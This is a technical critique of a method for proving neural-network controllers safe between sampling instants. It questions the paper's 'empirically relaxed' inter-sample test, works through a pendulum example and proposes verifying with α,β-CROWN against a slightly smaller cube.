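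One approach to covering the time between samples is to define a box that contains every possible difference between the plant's state during a sampling period and its state at the latest sample. The continuous system is safe if the invariant set, enlarged by this box, contains no unsafe states. This approach assumes that engineers can calculate the box with standard methods from bounds on the controller's output.

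If the sampling period is "sufficiently small", however, they allow the test to be "empirically relaxed", so only the set without the box has to avoid the unsafe states. They reason that, for large-scale physical objects, the box often shrinks to nothing as the period approaches zero.

This reasoning doesn't establish how short the period has to be. The box has some size at any period a computer can achieve, and the paper gives neither a threshold nor the periods and boxes for its 45 systems. Under the relaxed test, an invariant set may lie right next to the unsafe states, and the plant can then enter them between samples. A period that seems short may still be too long, as with the safety filter that failed at 1,000 updates per second.

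The allowance may be very small. A typical invariant set for the pendulum extends about 0.41 rad to either side of upright, with angular speeds of up to about 1.55 rad/s. If the period is 0.05 s, the pendulum at top speed turns 0.08 rad in one period, so the box would add almost a fifth to the set's range of angles. But if the angular acceleration is at most 12 rad/s², then by the T²/8 rule a limit on the angle needs an allowance of only 0.004 rad, or about 1% of the range.

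Song and colleagues also treat the sampled model as exact, so their proof does not allow for the one-step error. Their method could allow for it by using α,β-CROWN to check that every state in the cube moves into a slightly smaller cube, which leaves a margin for the error. Training already uses a cube that is 0.5% smaller as its target, but the final proof requires only that the states remain in the full-sized cube. An engineer would first have to convert ε into the transformed coordinates, because the neural network stretches distances by different amounts in different places.
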